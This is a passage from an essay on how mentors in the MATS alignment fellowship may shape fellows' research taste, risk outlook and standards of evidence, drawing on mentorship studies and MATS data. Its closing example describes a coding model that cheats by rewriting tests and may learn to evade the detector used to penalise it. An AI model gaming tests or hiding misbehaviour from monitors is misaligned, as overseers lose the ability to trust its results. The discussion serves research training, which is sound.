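| Later success of the protégé | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
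| Both of these, and in the top 25% of the field for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The adjusted ratios aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Ma and colleagues controlled for the protégé's own citations and for whether the protégé had a prizewinning co-author. A good mentor may help a student get both, so controlling for them may remove some of the mentor's influence too.

Their best evidence against selection is how the students' careers began. If future prizewinners had attracted better students, those students should have started ahead. But the two groups got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and the future prizewinners' students were behind for about ten years, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, before they overtook the others. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi suggests that more controversial work takes longer to win recognition.

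First jobs and early citations come after the training, though, so they can't show what the students were like before it. Ma and colleagues also found no difference in IQ in a sample of the students, but IQ is a crude measure of promise in research. And undergraduates may know about a mentor's ability that citation counts miss, because their tutors can tell them whose laboratory is exciting.

The influence could also run from student to mentor. In Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?*, Clauset, who studies scientific careers, suggests that an adviser may become prominent by working with great students. Some of the students who graduated before the prize might have helped to win it. Ma and colleagues found nearly the same raw ratios for students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize. That makes this explanation less likely for prizes given for recent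 work, but doesn't rule it out, because prizes often reward old discoveries.

Protégés did best when they worked on topics their mentors hadn't studied and coauthored only a small share of their papers with those mentors. This suggests that the most useful thing mentors pass on is something students can apply to a new subject. But more able students may be more likely to work independently. The share of joint papers is also misleading, because anyone who publishes hundreds of papers will have written only a small proportion of them with a former supervisor.

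Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* by counting joint papers only up to three years after graduation. Among 239,931 mentor–mentee pairs in the biosciences, mentees who wrote more of their papers with their mentor published more in highly cited journals during training but less afterwards. Zeng and colleagues describe their analyses as observational, so close collaboration may hold mentees back, or mentees who need more help may collaborate more closely.

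Ma and colleagues measured prizes, papers and careers. From these they infer that the future prizewinners may have passed on tacit knowledge to their protégés, such as how to choose a problem or frame a question. They offer this as "a possible account" and call for research that measures tacit knowledge directly.

Their figures could also be explained by mentors using their positions to help former students win honours. After adjustment, a protégé whose mentor belonged to the National Academy of Sciences had about 2.1 times the odds of being elected to it, a larger difference than the one for future prizewinners. Members of the academy elect new members, so a mentor inside it can nominate a former student and speak up for them. A prizewinner may be able to do the same with a prize committee. This would help the student's career even if the mentor had taught them nothing.

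### Assigning mentors at random

In *Social influence in career choice*, Eesley and Wang (2017) randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship course to mentors who had or hadn't been entrepreneurs, so students' preferences didn't determine which kind of mentor they got. Ma and colleagues say that random assignment is impossible in real settings because it might harm students' careers, but less was at stake in this course.

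The students worked in teams on an idea for a company during a ten-week course at Stanford. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment, each team had two mentors, who were expected to spend 5 to 10 hours with the students. The two kinds of mentor were similar in age, education and work experience. Eesley and Wang followed the students for about two years after graduation. According to Stanford Engineering's *How the right mentor can foster young entrepreneurs*, 37 per cent of those with an entrepreneur as mentor started or joined a new company, against 28 per cent of the others.

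The difference was largest among students who had not planned to start a company and whose parents weren't entrepreneurs. For them, an entrepreneur mentor raised the figure from 6 to 16 per cent. Among students with no such plans but entrepreneurial parents, the figure was 26 per cent with either kind of mentor. A mentor seems to matter more to someone who hasn't already absorbed the same thing elsewhere. If this holds for alignment, a mentor should influence a newcomer from physics more than someone who has been reading about AI catastrophe since school.

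Eesley and Wang also found that a few hours of contact with a mentor influenced whether students joined a young company, but not whether they took the more demanding step of founding one.

Students had about as much contact with their mentors as the minimum that a full-time MATS fellow can expect. But the course is only a rough guide to how a fellow might absorb an attitude. The organisers asked mentors to introduce students to people they knew, so a student might join a company because a mentor had introduced her to its founder, without having become any fonder of risk. The students had also chosen to take a course on entrepreneurship, and about three-quarters already hoped to start a company.

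Employers have used random assignment too. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment and Selection Effects of Formal Workplace Mentorship Programs*, gave mentors to a random subset of new recruits at an American call centre. The recruits were doing ordinary paid work, though not pursuing scientific careers.

### What alignment mentors select for

MATS selects in two steps. The programme first screens everyone, which makes the whole cohort more alike. Fellows and mentors then choose each other. Of the two steps, only the second can explain why a fellow resembles her own mentor more than she resembles other mentors.

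Research taste is an openly stated criterion at both steps. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. Each group of mentors, or stream, could decide whether to use it, and about 394 applicants took it for summer 2026. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports an average score of 54.2 for applicants whom at least one stream ranked as a candidate and 50.4 for the rest. The two groups' scores overlapped a lot, so a good score was far from decisive.

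Mentors also advertise their taste. MATS describes Neel Nanda's approach to interpretability as pragmatic, which means working out what stands between today's methods and what the field will need when artificial general intelligence arrives, then picking the parts of the problem that researchers can study on current models. MATS says this may mean using simple methods that never look inside the model. An applicant who finds such methods dull can apply elsewhere. If Nanda's fellows later prefer practical problems, they may well have preferred them when they applied.

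Mentors often describe what they want in more general terms than their choices reflect. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, says that a demanding application helps to find the best applicants, "not just those who look good on paper". MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compares applicants' scores with the streams' decisions. In interpretability streams, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher went with about three times the odds of being ranked, with other scores held equal. In streams on AI control and oversight, which look for ways to use and supervise AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, software engineering and soft skills mattered most. These estimates rest on only 41 ranked applicants for interpretability and 59 for control and oversight, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

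This sorting by skill probably also sorts people partly by their standards of evidence. A mathematician and a software engineer are likely to arrive with different ideas of what counts as a good explanation, and each is more likely to join a mentor with similar training. MATS also looks at applicants' publications, which give some idea of how careful they are. But the matching is incomplete, because a fellow and a mentor with the same background can still disagree about how many experiments a claim needs, and they may not find out until they write a paper together.

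Selection also depends partly on applicants' outlook on risk. MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", and it admits only about 4 to 7 per cent of them. For summer 2026 it also asked them to rank AI risks. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* says each applicant was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS therefore has a record of at least part of a fellow's outlook before she meets her mentor.

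The score may not show what she believed, because she was applying for a competitive fellowship and had a reason to give the answer she thought MATS wanted. Ranking one risk above another also doesn't show how likely she thinks either is. Two people could give the same ranking even if one had a p(doom) of 5 per cent for this century and the other 60 per cent. She is even less likely to have chosen a mentor for his despair or calm, unless he writes about it in public, as some alignment researchers do.

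Attitudes to publication and secrecy are the most promising place to look for influence. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* lists the other signals MATS collected: a coding test, a test of research taste, the applicant's engagement with AI safety and a ranking of risks. None of them concerns what a person would publish or withhold. A fellow who joins a mentor to work on evaluations may learn only later that the mentor shows drafts to three people and posts nothing for a month. Similarly, the young biologists joined an adviser for the topic and found out about the patents afterwards.

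The effect of a fellow's topic could still be mistaken for a mentor's influence, as it could with patents. Someone who chooses to study how AI might help make biological weapons probably expects to keep some results private. A fair test would compare fellows who work on the same topic under mentors with different habits.

The data MATS collects during the programme can't separate influence from selection either. Mentors rate fellows on four things, including mission alignment, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* But in an overview of its selection data, MATS (2026) reports that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had one general opinion of the fellow. A mentor may therefore rate a fellow highly on mission alignment only because they liked the fellow's code.

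In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows reported that their research taste had improved by an average of 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. These self-ratings may be too high, since people who have just spent three months on something tend to believe that it improved them. They also don't show whether fellows' taste moved closer to their mentors'. A fellow could give herself a higher score because she had come to judge problems as her mentor does, or because she had worked out why he was wrong.

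### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would start before applicants and mentors choose each other. Both groups would privately answer the same questions: how likely they think a defined catastrophe is by a given date, which of ten projects they would fund, how much more checking each of five results needs, and which of those results they would publish. Mentors would never see the applicants' answers, and the answers would not affect admission, so applicants would have less reason to say what they think mentors want to hear.

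Next, at least part of the matching would have to be random. To avoid hopeless pairings, each applicant could list every mentor she would be happy to work with, and each mentor could list every applicant he would accept. If an applicant and three mentors listed each other, a lottery would choose one of the three, subject to how many fellows each could take.

MATS fellows already face some uncertainty about which mentor they will get. Of the 108 who accepted an offer for summer 2026, MATS reports that 40 went to their first choice and 24 to their fourth or lower. These placements weren't random, because they depended on which mentors wanted whom. The Anthropic stream is closer to what the study needs. According to MATS, one application covers all the Anthropic mentors, and the stream later matches fellows to projects and mentors by interest. A lottery at that point would need fewer changes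 than one across the whole programme, but mentors who work together at one company may not differ enough in outlook for the study to detect an effect.

After a year everyone would answer the questions again, including people who had left the field. For a numerical answer such as p(doom), the analysis could fit the equation

later answer = a + λ × (mentee's first answer) + b × (mentor's first answer)

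Here a is the effect of whatever moved everyone, such as a frightening new model, and λ measures how far people stick to their own earlier views. The mentor's influence is b, which is zero if mentors make no difference. If b is 0.3, a mentor who began 10 points more pessimistic than another leaves a mentee 3 points more pessimistic on average. The comparison should be among mentees who had the same set of acceptable mentors, since only the draw within that set was random. It should also use the mentor's first answer, because by the end of the year the mentee may have changed the mentor's mind.

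One cohort might be enough to find a large effect. Suppose 60 fellows draw a pessimistic mentor and 60 an optimistic one, and each group begins half pessimist. If 30 per cent of the fellows who start out disagreeing with their mentor convert, and nobody else changes, the groups end up 65 and 35 per cent pessimist, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If only 10 per cent convert, the groups end up 55 and 45 per cent pessimist. A study that compared only the final figures would need nearly 400 fellows in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that smaller gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is between six and seven cohorts of the size that MATS planned for summer 2026. Fewer fellows would be needed if the analysis included their first answers, or if they gave a probability instead of a label.

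Even if a lottery assigned fellows to mentors, a fellow would also get her mentor's other mentees, his collaborators and perhaps a desk in his office, and she might pick up her pessimism from any of the people around him. To separate the mentor's influence from theirs, the study would need mentors with different outlooks who share an office and a group of colleagues.

MATS designed its analyses to improve admissions, and none is a study of this kind. An easy first step would be to ask the summer 2026 fellows to rank the same risks again a year after they applied, and to ask their mentors to do the same. Without a lottery, the rankings couldn't prove influence, but they could show whether fellows had moved towards their own mentors' views more than towards other mentors' views.

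## Instincts about which problems matter

Neel Nanda published a detailed account of research taste in 2025. He thinks taste is real and explains much of the difference between an experienced researcher and a novice. He also thinks that people mostly learn it, though talent helps, and that learning from a mentor is perhaps the fastest way to acquire it.

### What taste consists of

Nanda defines taste broadly, to include deciding which problem to work on, which odd result to pursue, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, and which finding to build a paper around. He groups these decisions because he thinks improving at one often helps with the others.

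He divides taste into four components. The first is intuition, the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time. The second is a conceptual framework, which in his field means knowing how language models work, which techniques exist and what each can reveal. This lets a researcher explain an intuition or overrule it. The third is a strategic picture of what people have tried, what remains open and which work would make advanced AI safer. The fourth is conviction, enough confidence in an idea to keep going when experiments fail.

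A mentee can get much of the framework and the strategic picture from reading and conversation, but developing intuition takes many examples. Nanda thinks conviction is largely a matter of personality, and he warns that people usually become confident in their ideas long before the ideas are any good. He often mentors people who start out too attached to a flawed idea, and finds that watching a few such ideas fail helps them a lot.

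### Why choosing problems is slow to learn

Nanda compares developing an intuition to training a neural network. An untrained network makes poor guesses and needs a lot of data to improve, as training corrects its mistakes. A researcher also starts with poor intuitions, and her data are ideas that worked or failed.

She can get these data by trying her own ideas and waiting to see what happens, which is trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. She can also ask her mentor which of two experiments to run. This is more like supervised learning, where each training example comes with an answer, and the mentor can give one in a minute. Papers provide answers too, but a biased set, because researchers seldom publish their failures.

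Trial and error works much better for learning to choose experiments than for learning to choose problems. Suppose a mentee finishes an experiment every other working day and a project every four months. In a year she sees the results of about 125 experiments but only three projects. If she picks the better of two options 65 per cent of the time, she would need about 85 outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that she does better than a coin toss. That would take about eight months of experiments or 28 years of projects.

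A new researcher knows at the end of a project whether she got a result, but it may be years before anyone knows whether the project mattered for safety. She also never sees what would have happened if she had chosen a different project. Nanda advises beginners to rely on mentors or established research directions for the big choices, and to start with skills that give quick feedback, such as coding and running experiments.

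The writer L Rudolf L reached similar conclusions by asking alignment researchers what mistakes a bright, technically able newcomer would probably fail to notice or be unable to fix quickly. L Rudolf L held structured interviews with Nanda, Lauro Langosco and one other researcher, talked informally with several more, and later became a MATS fellow under Owain Evans. The main answers were taste, suspicion of one's own results, and communication. Many people seemed to learn suspicion after one round of peer review, if they didn't already have it. Taste took longest to learn, and seemed to explain most of the gap between junior and senior researchers. Good doctoral students often said their adviser was much better at quickly judging whether a direction was promising, even when they matched the adviser in technical skill.

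This matters so much because the chances of choosing each step correctly multiply. A researcher with an 80 per cent chance at each step will complete a four-step proof 41 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent, the success rate falls to 13 per cent.

L Rudolf L also estimated how much time a mentor saves. A large experiment might take a month, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which makes the mentor about 7,000 times faster. That figure counts every hour of the month, and it falls to closer to 1,600 if only working hours are counted.

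L Rudolf L infers from this that mentoring is most valuable where feedback is slowest. But that depends on the mentor having good judgment, and where feedback is slow, the mentor has had little feedback too. A mentor who has done three projects a year for ten years has seen 30 outcomes of their own, plus those of other people's projects they have watched, but nobody has seen many outcomes on the largest questions in alignment. The interviews also add little independent support for Nanda's account, since he was one of the three people formally interviewed.

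### Predicting the mentor's answer

Nanda recommends a drill for learning more from each conversation with a mentor. Before asking a question, the mentee predicts the answer and the reasoning behind it. If the answer surprises her, she finds out what the mentor knew or noticed that she didn't. She then repeats the reasoning in her own words and asks what she has missed. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, has published a list of similar exercises.

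In an invented case, a mentee finds that a language model trained to give short answers also admits doubt less often. It now says it is unsure on 11 per cent of a set of hard questions, down from 15 per cent. She has three weeks left, and could either look for the same effect in three other models or search the training data for its cause. Before meeting her mentor, she writes down that she is 75 per cent confident he will want the cause, because he always asks why.

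He tells her to test the other models. When she asks why, he says he wouldn't spend three weeks explaining something that might be a fluke. She takes this to mean that a researcher should always check that an effect is general before explaining it. He disagrees, and says that if the figure had dropped to 2 per cent, he would have looked for the cause straight away, even in one model. He is bothered that she has trained the model only once, so a drop of four points could be chance. Saying this aloud makes him realise that training the same model twice more would answer the question in two days, and they agree to do that instead.

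She might not have noticed that she had misjudged him if she hadn't made the prediction, and the paraphrase kept her from going home with a rule he doesn't hold. The drill also helped the mentor improve on his first answer.

The new training runs will test his suspicion. If she had instead asked him whether overconfidence in models is worth studying, the same steps would have made his view just as clear, but she would have had no experiment to test it.

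### Learning the mentor instead of the problem

A mentee who practises on questions that no experiment can settle will get better at predicting her mentor's answers, but whether she gets better at choosing problems depends on how often he is right.

Suppose that one of two problems really is the better one to work on, and the mentor picks it with probability q. The mentee makes the same choice as him with probability f, whether he is right or wrong. She is right if he is right and she agrees with him, or if he is wrong and she doesn't:

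P(mentee is right) = qf + (1 − q)(1 − f)

If he is right 65 per cent of the time and she agrees with him 90 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.585 + 0.035, or 62 per cent.

Copying a mentor's judgments helps a beginner. If the mentor is right 65 per cent of the time, a mentee who agrees with him 70 per cent of the time is right 56 per cent of the time, and a drill that raised her agreement to 90 per cent would improve her choices. But she can't get past 65 per cent by copying him. If he does no better than chance on some question, she won't either. If a new kind of model has made his instincts misleading and he is right only 40 per cent of the time, agreeing with him 90 per cent of the time brings her down to 42 per cent.

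Copying also makes agreement less informative. If two mentees each copy the first mentor 90 per cent of the time, and depart from him independently of each other, they will agree on 82 per cent of choices. When they agree, they will be right about 65 per cent of the time, no more often than the mentor alone. Two people who were each right 62 per cent of the time, but had reached their views independently, would agree on only 53 per cent of choices, but would be right 73 per cent of the time when they agreed.

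The difference grows as more people agree. If ten independent people with that record all favoured the same problem, it would almost certainly be the better one, but if all ten were this mentor's mentees, the probability would still be about 65 per cent. Mentees often share a mentor, though usually with fewer than nine others. According to Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection*, the median fellow in the winter 2024–25 cohort had a mentor with three fellows.

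To do better than her mentor, a mentee has to disagree with him more often when he is wrong than when he is right. Suppose she goes along with 90 per cent of his good choices but only 70 per cent of his bad ones. She is then right 69 per cent of the time, although she agrees with him 83 per cent of the time, compared with 90 for the copier. To do this, she needs information that he lacks or ignores, such as a result of her own or an objection from someone in another group.

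The calculation is simplified, since real researchers have more than two problems to choose from, several may be worth solving, and a field may do better if its members spread out over them. Still, it shows why a mentee's ability to predict her mentor is a poor measure of her taste, unless something other than the mentor eventually tests the predictions.

One of MATS's organisers has described two ways the programme could fail. The field could fill up with naive, overconfident newcomers who repeat old mistakes because nobody absorbed the experts' understanding. It could also get stuck in its existing approaches if everyone absorbs that understanding and defers to the experts. MATS tries to prevent the first failure by giving fellows mentors, and the second by getting them to question their assumptions and argue with one another.

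Fellows seem to value absorbing experienced researchers' views more than some of the organised discussions of strategy. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, from 2024, quotes one former fellow who said the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". In winter 2023–24, MATS ran seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, which fellows attended unless they opted out. The median fellow went to four, and about half said they would have preferred fewer. MATS decided to make later discussions opt-in. In the alumni analysis, however, 82 per cent called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 per cent for mentorship. Peers who work under other mentors can probably raise the objections a mentee needs.

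### Whether MATS fellows' taste improves

MATS has published ratings of taste from both fellows and mentors for only one cohort, winter 2023–24. The fellows' ratings of themselves rose by an average of 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. MATS had asked them how well they could independently iterate on a research direction, for example by updating a proposal or abandoning an unproductive line of work. That question is mostly about steering a project once it has begun, so a fellow could deserve a nine and still have picked a problem that didn't matter.

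Self-ratings can't show that taste improved, even in this narrower sense. A fellow's idea of what deserves a seven may change during the programme. If she discovers how hard it is to judge a research direction, she might give herself a lower score even though she has improved. MATS offers this as one explanation for why some fellows' scores fell on its various questions. Higher scores are just as hard to interpret. If Nanda is right that conviction comes before good judgment, fellows should become more confident over three months whether or not their choices improve. To show improvement, MATS would have needed a record of those choices and how they turned out.

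The mentors separately rated the same fellows' taste at an average of 7.2 out of ten. They did this only once, halfway through, so their ratings don't measure change. A mentor also has to judge a fellow's choices partly by comparing them with what he would have done. So of the two invented mentees above, he may think the one who copies him 90 per cent of the time has better taste than the one who agrees with him less but is right more often.

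More recent data don't settle the question. Mentors gave fellows in cohorts six to nine four ratings, none of which was for taste. The ratings mostly reflected one general opinion of the fellow, which accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* That opinion may include the mentor's view of the fellow's taste, but there is no way to separate it out. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four cohorts, according to MATS's overview. Fellows also write research plans, which are closer to a record of how they choose problems, but MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the marks for these plans matched mentors' ratings only weakly. In MATS's alumni survey from late 2025, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, a category that doesn't distinguish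 taste from coding ability, and 30 credited it with strengthening their résumé.

The nearest thing to a direct measurement is the research-taste test that some applicants took for summer 2026. Scores had almost no correlation with MATS's overall score for technical and research skills, so the test seems to measure something different. MATS found that mentors ranked 47 per cent of applicants with the top grade on the test as candidates, and 12 per cent of those with the bottom grade. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 per cent of the time.

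The test had modest success at predicting what mentors want. This doesn't show that high scorers choose better problems, because MATS compared scores with mentors' choices, not with how research turned out. The test may simply favour applicants who already think like mentors, and so add to the selection described in the previous section. MATS also flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools, and their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top grade's average of 64.4. An applicant with a good chatbot can therefore score as well as one with excellent taste, though most mentors didn't rank the flagged applicants.

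### The dispute over interpretability

The clearest case of possible copying is in interpretability. In winter 2023–24, 44 per cent of the research by MATS fellows was on interpretability, 18 per cent on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and 17 per cent on oversight and control. Nanda alone mentored 10 of the 63 fellows, more than a third of those working on interpretability. MATS recognised that its choices could affect the whole field, since it was taking about 60 fellows and estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

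Some researchers already doubted that the field should do so much interpretability research. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) attacked most of the reasons people gave for expecting it to reduce risk. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought interpretability was worth pursuing simply because it was the most promising way to understand how deep learning works. But Ngo agreed that, judging by Charbel-Raphaël's figures for junior researchers' projects, people were probably giving it too much weight.

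After MATS's eighth cohort, in an online discussion mainly about whether fellows understand existential risk, one critic recalled objecting to the large share of interpretability projects in winter 2023–24. The critic had worried that strong engineers who couldn't judge how useful interpretability was would go into it anyway because they deferred to a particular set of senior researchers. The critic thought the field would now be in a meaningfully worse state if MATS had continued like that.

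The 44 per cent share largely reflects how many places MATS gave to interpretability mentors, because it chose its mentors first and then looked for fellows who met their requirements. It doesn't prove that anyone deferred. Interpretability was also the most popular topic among applicants to the next two cohorts, who hadn't yet worked with a MATS mentor, so the preference looks more like a result of selection than something mentors passed on.

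They may still have picked up the enthusiasm from senior researchers at a distance. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about the field, interpretability was one of the three directions that most excited interviewees. Some also counted a lack of independent thought among the AI safety movement's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological island". If so, an applicant might defer to a mentor's views for years before the two meet.

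Fellows had some freedom once in the programme, mostly within the topic they had applied for. In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. In winter 2023–24, the most common arrangement was for the mentor to shape the project.

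In the same discussion, another participant defended leaving the choice of problems to mentors. This person argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs people who can execute them. Alignment research has also become technically harder, because keeping up with new models takes complicated training setups. If this is right, a junior engineer doesn't need to know whether interpretability is the best use of her time.

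For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit only 80. This supports the claim that mentors have more projects than people to work on them, but not that the projects are the right ones. The critic answered that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time, and that mentors with similar beliefs will propose similar projects. Someone else questioned whether good ideas were plentiful, since the field seemed to have few that were likely to solve alignment. The defender replied that a good idea was one that combined tractability and usefulness about as well as possible, and expected progress to come from many small advances in parallel rather than from an outright solution.

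They disagree mainly about how good the mentors' choices already are. If mentors are usually right, a junior who executes their ideas well is more useful than one who spends months questioning them. If mentors are right only a little more often than chance, the field gains more from people who can tell when the mentors are wrong. The defender's argument also has a drawback. When 28 fellows work on interpretability because their mentors have projects for them, an applicant who sees the crowded subfield could easily assume that 28 more people had judged it important.

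For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44 to 35 per cent of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17 to 27 per cent. For the following winter, it recruited 12 advisers to rate would-be mentors. Filan and Kidd call this a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select the specific project. MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied, and it describes the change in research mix as deliberate.

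So a few experienced people corrected what other experienced people had encouraged. This makes the field depend less on any one mentor's taste and more on the advisers'. Filan and Kidd partly allowed for this. MATS normally accepted mentors whom the advisers rated at least seven out of ten. It also took some rated between five and seven to make the research more varied, partly to offset the advisers' biases.

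Nanda has since changed his mind about part of the original programme. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast interview with him, said Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead. By the time he advertised for fellows in 2025, Nanda had supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Any of his fellows who had adopted the ambitious vision on his authority were left with a conclusion he no longer held, though those who had also learned his reasons could better judge whether to change their minds too.

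He still sees interpretability as useful alongside other methods, so his change of mind doesn't mean the critics were right about everything. Outsiders object to both the older and newer approaches. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that reverse-engineering models, which researchers have tried for more than a decade, will pay off in practice. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the newer approach, which measures progress by whether a method helps with a concrete safety task. It objects that a method then has to beat simpler ones that never look inside the model, so research survives if it scores well, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

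This last dispute is partly about how to learn taste. Researchers who choose problems with measurable results find out sooner when they are wrong, and so do their mentees. But they may come to prefer problems that are easy to measure. Fellowships encourage the same preference, because a fellow has about ten weeks to produce something. One MATS mentor has pointed out that even if mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, fellows' careers benefit most from achievements that other people can easily recognise. The mentor had spent most of a three-month internship in 2017 thinking, and produced a few blog posts. Some of the taste that fellows seem to inherit from mentors may therefore come from the fellowship's short timetable.

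Dates could help distinguish copying from independent judgment. If most of Nanda's former fellows gave up on the ambitious vision shortly after he did, they may have been following him, although the same new evidence could have persuaded them all. Fellows who gave it up years earlier, or who still defend it against him, are more likely to have judged for themselves.

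## Standards of evidence

A mentee who has chosen a problem still has to decide when she has solved it. She learns how much evidence is enough when her mentor asks for one more comparison or refuses to believe a plot that looked fine to her.

### Failed experiments and what to leave out

New researchers often have a mistaken idea of how experiments go. *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001), by Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson, describes how doctoral students in laboratory and field sciences unlearn it. Lecturers choose undergraduate experiments because they work, so a student who gets the wrong answer has usually made a mistake. In doctoral research, experiments fail all the time, and students have to learn that this is normal. They also learn to leave most of the failures out of their papers, so the work looks much smoother than it was.

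Alignment mentees have to learn which failures a reader needs to know about. Suppose a mentee tests ten prompts to see whether any of them makes a model conceal information, and one produces an effect that is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If none of the prompts has any effect, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A reader who hears only about the successful prompt will think the chance was 5 per cent. If three more runs crashed because the server was full, she can safely leave those out. When her mentor says "just show the one that worked", he may only want a shorter slide, but she could take it as a rule for papers.

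### Students' attitudes and their supervisors'

A questionable research practice is a choice in designing, analysing or reporting a study that makes the evidence look stronger than it is, such as reporting only the prompt that worked. *Questionable research practices in student final theses* (Krishna and Peter, 2018) surveyed 207 psychology students and recent graduates at 40 German universities about 11 such practices. Respondents said whether they had used each one in their thesis, how sensible or problematic they thought it was, and what they believed their supervisor thought of it.

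Most students disapproved of the practices and believed that their supervisors did too. The correlation between students' own attitudes and those they attributed to their supervisors averaged 0.41, so either one accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in the other. Students who thought their supervisor was more tolerant also admitted to more of the practices.

The students' own attitudes explained part of this link for practices in analysis and reporting. That part was modest, with each extra point of perceived tolerance on a five-point scale associated with about 3 percentage points more of the practices. The average student admitted to 10.5 per cent of them. For practices in study design, such as stopping data collection once the result looks right, the students' own attitudes had no detectable role. Krishna and Peter suggest that supervisors sometimes influence students' behaviour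 without changing their attitudes.

The survey is correlational, so it can't show that supervisors cause students' attitudes in psychology, where it was done, let alone in alignment. The statistical model still worked when Krishna and Peter reversed it, so that students' own attitudes predicted the attitudes they saw in their supervisors. In *It is advisor attitudes that are likely to shape students’ attitudes*, a summary for general readers, Krishna and Peter accept that students may have projected their own opinions onto their supervisors, who did not answer the survey themselves.

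Many students couldn't say what their supervisor thought. For example, 199 gave their own opinion of stopping data collection once the desired result appears, but only 115 gave their supervisor's. The subject had probably never come up for many of the others, so they would have had to work out the standard themselves.

*Leaving academia*, a survey of doctoral researchers, found weak to moderate correlations between the questionable practices they saw around them and a poor research climate. The correlations don't establish which causes the other, since bad practices can spoil a climate as well as result from one.

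### One result and two mentors

Alignment researchers also disagree about how much a result on today's models applies to far more capable ones, a question psychologists seldom have to consider. This disagreement affects what a mentee learns.

She is studying a coding model that sometimes cheats by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program. She adds a stage of training that penalises the model whenever an automatic detector catches it cheating. Before this training, the detector flags 36 of 300 tasks, and afterwards it flags none. She shows a bar chart of the results to two mentors, Daniel and Victor.

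Daniel wants a measured effect on current models, and he distrusts the chart. Any extra training might reduce cheating, so he asks for a control: the same model, trained for just as long on ordinary programming tasks with no penalty. He also points out that she measured the result with the same detector she used in training, so the model may have learned to cheat in ways the detector misses. He tells her to read the transcripts herself, without knowing which model wrote them. Two weeks later she has these figures:

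| Model | Cheating the detector found, of 300 tasks | Cheating she found by reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 39 |
| Control, ordinary extra training | 21 | 24 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0 | 6 |

On the chart, cheating had appeared to fall from 12 per cent to zero. Compared with the control, and counting the cheating that the detector missed, the fall is from 8 to 2 per cent. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Daniel asks her to repeat the training with two other random seeds. When the figures come out much the same, he tells her to write up the result, using "reduces" instead of "eliminates".

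Victor wants an argument that would hold for a much more capable system, and a perfect score from the detector wouldn't have impressed him. He sees two possible explanations for it. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have stopped cheating where the detector would notice. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if it stopped) / P(result if it hides)

Both explanations predict that the detector will find nothing, so that result barely changes the odds between them. Reading the transcripts helps a little. The number of cheats the detector missed rose from three to six, as Victor would expect if the model were hiding, but the numbers are too small to prove it. A more capable model might also fool human readers, who would then find nothing under either explanation.

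Victor then gives her an argument that needs no experiment. The penalty depends only on what the detector can detect. If two models differ only in ways it can't detect, they get the same penalty, so the penalty can't favour the honest one. The argument holds however capable the models are, and Victor would publish it without a graph.

Daniel accepts the argument but thinks it proves less than Victor wants. Training could still make the model honest for some other reason, perhaps because honesty is easier to learn than keeping track of a detector. Whether it is easier is a question about real models, so someone has to run the experiment. Victor replies that the answer may change as models improve, because keeping track of a detector gets easier for them.

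Daniel and Victor agree about the statistics. Daniel is judging whether this training reduces cheating in this model, and the mentee has good evidence that it does. Victor is judging whether it would make a much more capable system safe, and nobody has shown that it would. If the mentee had worked with only one of them, she might not have noticed that these are separate claims.

Daniel would also have taught her to ask what else could have caused the effect, and she might have concluded that arguments without data are only speculation. From Victor she would have learned to ask what else would predict the same result, and perhaps to dismiss experiments on current models as a waste of time. She could have drawn these sweeping conclusions without either mentor stating them.

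### Evidence that something will not happen

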